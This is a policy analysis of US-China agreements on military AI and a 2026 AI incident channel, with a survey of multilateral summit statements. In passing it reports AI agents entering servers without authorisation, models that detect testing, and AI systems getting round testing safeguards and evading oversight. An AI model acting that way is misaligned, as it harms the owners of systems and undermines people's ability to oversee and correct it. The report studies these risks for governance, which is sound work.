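Each government published its own summary. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same English wording in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

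The American readout adds that both leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI more broadly and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout omits this, but a few hours later the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), with an equivalent sentence. It also includes Xi's complaint that the United States was using national security as a pretext to contain other countries.

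The Los Angeles Times wrote that both sides had agreed in Lima to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the readouts mention only the decision to use them. Command and control also includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the software that sorts their data and the links that carry orders, and the readouts don't rule out AI in any of these. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision.

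### Why the nuclear promise was possible

Neither government had to give up anything it wanted. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said at a briefing in Lima that he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Probably no leader in either country would want a machine to decide whether to use them.

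The promise also matched what both governments already said about their weapons. The United States had made the same commitment in 2022, together with Britain and France, during a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had not, but it says that it would never use nuclear weapons first and that it keeps only a minimal deterrent, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Human control of launches is consistent with that policy.

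The Lima understanding required no inspection either, so neither side had to show the other a launch procedure, a computer or a warhead. A serious agreement on runaway AI would have extended to commercial laboratories and data centres and raised the question of who may buy which chips.

In November 2023 the United States had proposed a broader political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 55 countries endorsed but China declined to sign. Camp and Bachman suggest that China may have been unwilling to limit its military options. A pledge covering only nuclear launches would leave nearly all of those options open.

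The promise would have been just as easy to make a year earlier, so its ease does not explain the timing. China agreed only after months of resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). At the briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to back a similar commitment at a conference in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied that he could not speak for Beijing. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today." China has long been reluctant to discuss its growing arsenal, and it may have agreed because a statement about who decides on a launch does not open the number of warheads to negotiation. Sullivan himself distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where, from measures to avoid mistakes.

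Sullivan defended the statement as a beginning, saying "you need to start somewhere". He thought the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in these fields. He also admitted that he had no assurance Trump would carry the agreement forward. He later said he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. The two governments had scheduled a second round of talks, according to the Fudan University researchers, but never held it.

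### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their governments had already agreed to resume the AI dialogue and open an incident channel. The main account of what the two leaders decided about weapons comes from a television interview given the next day by Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who leads the American side of the dialogue.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent using the administration's term "SI", for super intelligence. He said both presidents agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These promises differ in scope. The first covers every military decision in which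 AI has a part, including routine ones such as how to route a supply truck. The other two cover only major actions, and the last concerns only the launch, so it would permit AI to run an operation that a person had started.

Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is broader and less definite than Bessent's. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should jointly guard against the security risks of AI and keep it "under human control". The two accounts are compatible, but Xinhua's describes a proposal from Xi, and the quoted passage does not mention armed forces.

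Trump described the conversation in more general terms. He told NBC that he and Xi thought at least some minimum limits on SI were good. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек* reports that he spoke at the White House of safety measures the two countries would introduce together. He was much less willing to limit nuclear arsenals, telling Reuters that he liked the idea but would find such an agreement very hard to negotiate, according to 張 (2026) in *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*.

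VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks includes the agreement on military decisions. The evidence for it is one minister's recollection, in which the scope of the promise changes from sentence to sentence. After the Lima meeting, by contrast, two official texts contained the same phrase.

### What the promises would mean in practice

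The table applies the basic questions about any agreement of this kind to both understandings.

| Question | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the leaders promise? | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | By Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions, or at least in major ones |
| Whom does it bind? | Both governments, politically but not legally | The same, if China accepts Bessent's account |
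| How would a breach be noticed? | No agreed method | No agreed method |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

Governments can keep promises about weapons more easily than promises about commercial AI, because they can simply give orders to their own forces.

Verification is harder because no satellite can show whether a person or a program gave the order to fire. To check that, inspectors would need access to some of the most secret systems either country has. For the same reason, a government that kept its word could not prove it. Each side therefore has to rely on the other's interest in keeping people in charge. That interest is strong for nuclear weapons but weaker for drones and air defences, where a slower decision can lose a battle.

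The Fudan researchers warn that AI makes it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an autonomous drone sank a foreign patrol boat by mistake, the government responsible could say that no human had approved the strike, but that would admit a breach of the Shenzhen understanding. If it said that someone had approved the strike, it would seem to be admitting a deliberate attack. Unless the understanding makes it safe to report a malfunction, the government would have good reason to say nothing.

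TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough. Suppose the commander of an air-defence post has ninety seconds to act. Her software has classified a radar track as an incoming missile, worked out where it came from and recommended a strike on the launcher. She doesn't have time to examine the raw data. The software's last thirty recommendations were correct, and her own people will die if she refuses and is wrong, so she approves the strike.

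The strike complies with any of Bessent's versions because a human was involved. But the software chose the target, supplied the evidence and in effect set the deadline, and she did little more than consent. If she had instead authorised the system that morning to fire on any track it rated above a certain level of confidence, a person would still have taken part, but hours before the target existed. It's also unclear whether a strike on one launcher counts as a major operation, even though it could start a war.

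A stricter rule could require that the person see the underlying evidence, have time to question it and be free to refuse without penalty. But this would slow decisions, and speed is much of what armed forces want from AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a strategy in early 2026 for an "AI-first" force. The Lima promise was easy to accept because neither side wanted what it ruled out, but the Shenzhen promise is easy to accept only while "involved" stays undefined.

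A recent American case shows that human involvement is a weak safeguard against AI errors. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, relays a CNN report that US forces nearly boarded a merchant ship because a chatbot used by an intelligence analyst had misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. People handled the analyst's report at every stage, but none of them caught the mistake until officers looked more closely just before the operation and found that AI had helped to write the report. The commander at the air-defence post would not have time for such a check.

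## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue about AI. If one country's AI agent entered the other's government server by mistake, the first country could use the channel to say quickly that no one had ordered it. The agreement is the closest the two governments have come to a promise about AI that spreads by accident. But when their leaders met in Shenzhen two months later, the governments had still not told the public which incidents the channel would cover.

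### From Beijing to Washington

The process began with Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, announced that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He mentioned no safety commitments. Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no similar statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reviewed the plans that summer.

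The two governments wanted different things from the talks. In May Bessent said the aim would be to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, and that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones, and that the two sides had not yet settled the dates, place or delegations. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

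Before the formal talks, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met informally with China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety*. The first formal round followed in September as part of the trade negotiations. Bessent chaired it with China's lead trade negotiator, Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

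Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on the incident channel at the meetings the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*, American officials announced the plan before the presidents met. So the presidents mostly endorsed what their trade teams had prepared.

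### The two texts

The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as a fact sheet late on 25 September. China published its own list the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which places AI seventh.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese passages on AI, which are nearly identical. Both set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and record an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese version "in November 2026". The other difference is that the American version refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese version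 refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry did not confirm this. It said it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and kept "AI" in its own text.

The difference in names doesn't matter as long as both governments mean the same technology. But outside the Trump administration, "super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, and few would apply the term to the agent that opened files on the Medicare portal. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover such a case. The White House evidently doesn't intend this, since it offers "SI" as a replacement for "AI", but an official who didn't want to report an incident could use the ambiguity as an excuse.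 A shared definition of an incident would remove the ambiguity.

Neither passage contains such a definition. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The passages also set no deadline for a warning, name no offices and specify no consequence for failing to send one. They commit the governments to establish a channel but not to send warnings through it.

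The channel may also overlap with a second arrangement. At the same summit, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). If an AI agent strayed into a naval network, either line might seem the right one to use, and the officials on each could assume that the others had already called.

### The November talks

Bessent described the American aims most fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

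As Bessent explained it, the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This is narrower than the September wording, which covered any "incident" and did not specify whose models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list model testing or human control among the subjects for the dialogue.

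In early October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had described Chinese expectations for the November talks in a post titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Its author had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The post said the talks should define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information. It also called for consequences for failing to report, which goes further than anything Bessent has proposed in public. The post suggests that some people in Beijing want more than a telephone number, though it is not an official negotiating position.

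The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little new on the channel. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Back in Washington the next day, he spoke of joint safeguards and added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). An incident channel is compatible with both remarks, since a duty to warn another government need not restrict what any company builds.

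After Bessent's speech, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations. The report predates the meeting, so it can't show whether the round took place or produced a text.

### How a warning would travel

Suppose an American company testing an agent asks it to collect figures on rice harvests. The agent gets into a closed server at a Chinese provincial office and copies some files. Five things then have to happen for the channel to work.

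| Step | What it requires | What existed in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company detects the intrusion | Monitoring of agents while they run, or prompt checks of the records | Each company's own practice |
| The company reports it at home | A legal duty to tell a national authority | Some narrower rules, such as California's, but no national duty that clearly covers such a case |
| An official judges it against a threshold | An agreed definition of a reportable incident, and staff who can apply it | No published threshold |
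| The official tells a named counterpart | A contact on each side who can be reached at any hour | An agreement to establish the channel, but no published staffing |
| Both sides respond | Agreed steps, such as stopping the agent, saving the logs and repairing the server | No published procedure |

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel would probably also need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions. The Medicare case shows why the domestic rules matter, since a government can't notify the other about a breach that only the company knows of.

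The Chinese office might also notice the intrusion before the American company did, as Hugging Face did in July. Beijing would then use the channel to ask whether the intruder was an American agent. To find out which company had been running one, the American official would need a contact at every major developer and the power to make them search their logs. Neither government's text mentions such enquiries.

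An AI accident could look like an attack if the two governments have no way to reassure each other. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the passage.

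The assurance is hard to give convincingly because a spy agency would say the same thing. If Chinese officials had already caught the intruder, the Americans could easily claim that it was only a stray agent, and the claim would be hard to check. A warning that arrived before anyone in China had noticed would be much more believable, since a spy who announced the intrusion would lose the access. A fast warning would therefore help with trust as well as repairs. After discovery, the Americans would have to support their claim with evidence, such as the agent's task and a log of its actions, which the company might not want to show to a rival government.

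### Two thresholds

Triolo suggested that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. These were predictions rather than complete rules, but an agreement would have to settle several cases that would trigger a warning under one and not the other.

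| Incident | Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access by an agent | Chan's trigger, serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent opens closed files on a foreign statistics portal and does little damage | Warn | No warning |
| An agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down | Warn | Warn |
| Thieves steal the weights of a frontier model | No warning, unless an agent broke in | No warning until serious harm follows |
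| AI trading programs cause a market crash while using only accounts they are allowed to use | No warning | Warn |

An intrusion like the Australian one falls in the first row. Triolo's test would require the government responsible to report it as soon as it knew that an agent had got in without permission. Chan's test would not require a report, because the damage was slight.

The access test is quicker to apply than a harm test. An official can often establish within hours that an agent entered a system without permission, but measuring the harm may take weeks. OpenAI said it delayed telling Australia partly because it wanted to understand the facts, and a harm test would give every company the same excuse. The access test also helps the channel prevent misunderstandings, because a harmless intrusion can still look like espionage.

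A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials would stop reading them closely, even if few of the cases in which OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations concerned China. With a high threshold, the channel might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked.

Governments could use both tests, each at a different level. Technical staff would exchange short notices about unauthorised access, and reports of serious harm would go to ministers. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that the two leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

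Neither test handles theft well. Someone can steal a model's weights without any agent breaking in and before anyone suffers serious harm, but this may be the last moment when a warning is useful. Bessent also named this danger in May, when he spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, who listed a stolen model first among the events that a definition of "incident" might have to cover.

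### The hotline of 1963 and the convention of 1986

Some commentators have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum on a direct link. Its annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a radio backup through Tangier, and the exchange of machines and coding equipment. Each government agreed to deliver incoming messages promptly to its own leader. The link opened that August.

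The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When American carrier aircraft took off after an attack on the USS *Liberty*, a US Navy ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going to help the ship. LaRoche is asking for this kind of assurance about AI agents. But Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing and could call them back, whereas a government may know less than the victim about what its companies' agents are doing.

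The 1963 memorandum between the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and left each government to decide when to use it. In 1971 the two countries added a duty to warn, agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The US-China AI channel may develop in the same order, although eight years would be a long time to wait for a duty to warn about AI incidents.

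States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, after Chernobyl. It requires a state to give notice "forthwith" of an accident that releases or is likely to release radioactive material, if the material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply further details that help others protect themselves. Each party names a contact point. The duty also covers accidents at private companies under the state's control, which is where AI incidents would also occur. Both the United States and China are parties.

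The convention does not define how much radiation matters to another country's safety or set a penalty for late notice, and it lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI convention could have similar limits and still be useful. It would need a list of what to report, such as the model involved, the task it was given, the systems it accessed, whether it is still running, and how to block its access.

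The published 2026 texts contain neither working details like those in the 1963 hotline agreement nor a duty to notify like the one in the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. This is partly because such agreements take time to negotiate, and the hotline agreement itself came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

China's record with other crisis lines is another reason for caution. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military meetings, including talks on safety at sea. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call. Beijing has tended to withdraw contact when relations are bad, which is when a crisis line is most useful.

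In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren still take those maritime talks as a model for AI. They argue that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both sides get something practical from them. An AI channel limited to stray agents might meet these conditions. If its staff exchanged test messages and small notices every month, cutting it off would at least deprive both sides of something they use.

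### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society argues that bureaucracy may be a more immediate limit on the talks than distrust. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who best understand how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to act, and those with that power can't judge a model.

Much of the US expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Leading developers voluntarily let CAISI test their models, but it can't hold back a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, has direct access to the president but only a small staff and little experience with AI.

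China also splits responsibility for AI policy among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army, but in Asia Society's assessment no body has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. A warning from American engineers might therefore reach a Chinese diplomat who lacked the technical knowledge to interpret it, and an engineer who understood it might not be authorized to reply.

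Secrecy adds to the difficulty. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities to decide which models the US government should examine before release. If the threshold for examination is secret, American officials can't easily explain to Chinese officials why a particular model is dangerous. The Energy Department has also run classified evaluations of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical dangers may be an easier subject for early exchanges than hacking.

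The paper argues that leaders' support without capable agencies "produces a channel rather than a process". That may be too pessimistic about simple warnings, since a duty officer with a good script can pass on the time, the address and the name of a model. The lack of capable agencies does more damage when someone has to decide whether an incident qualifies, or order a company to shut an agent down.

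### Chips, copying and published weights

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. Trump said after the summit that limits on advanced chips would stay, although he might allow sales of older ones. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage AI risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Beijing could see such cooperation as helping to make American dominance safer.

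The same two trade teams handle the AI dialogue and the tariff talks. The channel therefore has the backing of senior officials who meet often, but it is also easy to use as leverage. Sheehan warns against a deal in which China offers more safety in return for looser chip controls, because a country that adopts safeguards as a concession won't put real effort into them. He writes that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want only such a deal.

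American complaints about copying and hacking are another obstacle. American officials have accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. The United States also complains of Chinese hacking of its infrastructure and theft of its companies' secrets. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda for the September summit, along with the risks of frontier AI. An American company asked to describe how its agent escaped would worry about giving competitors useful details, and a Chinese company would worry that its logs could be used as evidence against it.

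Open-weight models cause a more basic problem because anyone can download and run them, while the channel relies on some company being able to see what an agent is doing and stop it. If a criminal in a third country runs an agent on weights that a Chinese company has published, the company has no logs of the agent's activity and cannot shut it down. Beijing may have nothing to report, and under Bessent's wording it isn't clear whether the incident still involves one of China's models. The same applies to open models from American companies.

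A warning would still help defenders recognise the model and block its methods, but it couldn't recall weights that had already been published. A government worried about such models would have to act before publication, and limits on publication would hurt the many Chinese companies that release their weights. If Bessent pressed his original aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, Chinese officials could easily see this as a trade measure.

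### The fear of revealing weaknesses

A useful warning gives a rival information about how to do damage. It may reveal that a model can defeat a certain kind of defence, that a company failed to notice its own agent for weeks, or that a government server has a security flaw. Even in Australia, an American ally, the agency in charge of the Medicare portal wanted a say in what OpenAI published.

Governments also have a legal reason to stay silent. A state's responsibility can depend on what it knew, as in the Corfu Channel case, so if a law makes companies report incidents to the government, the government can no longer claim it was unaware of them. An agreement could reduce this fear of liability by stating that a warning is not an admission of fault and by limiting how the recipient may use the information.

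Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even when tensions are high, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. According to EconoTimes, Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing important, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. A first notice could contain little more than a time, an affected address and a statement that the agent has stopped. If the recipient believed it, that would be enough to prevent some misunderstandings.

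### The case for acting in parallel

Under Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", each country would restrain its own developers for its own security. This would let the two countries make progress without settling most of these disputes. The most important decisions would be domestic, and the dialogue would help each country make its own AI safer. Sheehan would see a binding agreement as a bonus, whereas others argue that the United States should sign nothing.

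Sheehan thinks the talks should serve two purposes. One is to exchange knowledge, above all about how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. American researchers have worked on such tests for longer, but China has more experience with regulation, including compulsory registration and testing of models, labels on AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots. Sheehan does not want the United States to copy that system, which grew out of censorship, but he thinks it could learn from how the system works. If technical exchanges looked too risky, officials could discuss only general approaches.

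The channel's other purpose is to let each side see what the other is doing. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes a certain danger very seriously, the Americans have no reason to accept this on trust. But they can ask how China tests for it, and the answers will often show whether anyone has thought hard about it. Sheehan calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions. The answers can't prove that a safeguard is in use, and a well-briefed delegation could describe tests that no company runs.

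Other specialists have similarly modest expectations. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of September may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home.

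Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops. Self-interest gives a government little reason to prevent harm that would fall mostly on foreigners, and even less in a close race. A government that thinks it could lose the lead by waiting a month may cut short a test it knows is worthwhile, and without an agreement, no partner could hold it to finishing the test. Parallel action is also not enough when an agent crosses a border, because someone still has to contact the other country.

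He answers that governments would have to "adapt quickly" if the approach failed. But he doesn't say how they would know it had failed, and binding terms take time to prepare. Inspectors need training, companies need reporting rules, and each side must find out what the other will accept. The talks could begin some of that work now without committing anyone to a treaty. A practical test of the parallel approach would be whether Washington and Beijing each pass a domestic reporting rule, because either can do so without the other's consent, and until they do, they will have few incident reports to share through the channel.

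## Joint statements by many governments, from Bletchley to Bridgetown

Most governments have no frontier AI developer under their jurisdiction and take no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Since 2023 they have dealt with the risks of AI mainly through joint statements, which are political commitments that any leader can sign. Signatories may promise certain conduct (for instance, that nobody on their territory will build certain systems), promise testing, or only express concern. The summit texts of 2023 and 2024 covered loss of control, but the next two did not. The subject returned in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

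### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They warned of risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and accepted that the harm could be catastrophic. They agreed only to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop domestic policies, which could differ from country to country. No government made promises about how AI systems on its territory would behave, and the declaration left the main responsibility for safety, including testing, with developers.

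On the second day, ten of those countries and the European Union met the leading developers without China. They agreed that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models before and after release. Even at the first summit, fewer than half as many governments discussed testing as expressed concern.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described the danger much more precisely. They wrote of models that might "evade human oversight", for example through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission, which is close to what this report means by uncontrolled spread. They also agreed to work out, by the following summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

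Companies promised more than the ministers did. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would decide what level of risk from a model was intolerable and publish its method for staying below that level. If it could not reduce the risk enough, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This commits them to specific actions and is strong on paper, but each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. Several signatories had not published their methods by the deadline they had accepted, the opening of the next summit.

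### Paris and New Delhi

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris in February 2025. Its final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office released, lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, jobs, competition and the environment. The signatories mention safety mainly when they say they want AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also praise the earlier summits for their work on safety, but do not mention loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had agreed in Seoul to work out.

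The *AI Action Summit Declaration* from the French president's office lists 58 countries among the signatories, while Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* put the number of countries at 61. China, France and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned that "excessive regulation" could kill an industry that was just taking off. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A tougher text might have won over Britain, but it would have given the United States more to object to.

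India's AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. They wanted AI to be secure, trustworthy and robust, and they listed voluntary projects to spread its benefits and share resources, but they did not promise to test or control it. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, but his government could still endorse the declaration because nothing in it amounted to governance.

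### The Council of Europe's convention

One treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Britain, the European Union and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later. China has not joined. The convention binds only those that ratify it.

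The convention's main purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Two of its articles concern how AI systems behave. Article 12 requires each party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to those three values, and to consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. Both articles require parties to make an effort but not to guarantee a result, so an AI system's misbehaviour would not in itself be a breach.

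The convention does not specifically require states to prevent AI systems from copying themselves, protect model weights from theft, or warn another country that an agent has entered its computers. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise after the United States pressed in negotiations to limit the treaty to public bodies.

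The Medicare breach shows how little of this would apply to a stray agent. The convention exempts research on systems that developers have not yet released, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI was using its agent in internal training and testing. If the agent had read patients' records, a lawyer could have argued that the testing threatened their privacy. The agent instead opened files on a portal of aggregate statistics, which makes that argument much weaker. Even a successful argument would not lead to a penalty, because the convention has no court. Its parties report to a conference and settle their disputes by negotiation.

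### The call for red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including former heads of state and ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but no government did. The call asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line is a use or behaviour that no party may allow under any circumstances. Three research organisations, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the call.

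The organisers offered examples of bans, including on giving AI control of nuclear launches, on mass surveillance and on AI that impersonates people, though the call does not fix a list. Two other examples directly concern control of AI. They would forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them.

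Governments would find both the ban on self-copying and the rule on shutdown hard to apply. A ban on systems that *can* copy themselves depends on tests of ability, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. It would also need a definition of copying, because an agent that can run ordinary commands can already copy files. The shutdown rule is easier to apply to a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but nearly impossible to apply to one with published weights. Read strictly, it would end the open release of any model that could escape control, which China and many smaller developers would surely oppose.

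No such agreement existed on 4 December 2026, four weeks before the deadline. The nearest thing to an agreed red line was Biden and Xi's statement in Lima about nuclear launches, which is not enforced in any way.

### The September 2026 statement

On 21 September 2026, during the annual meetings of the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short joint statement, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories noted that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The statement's central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

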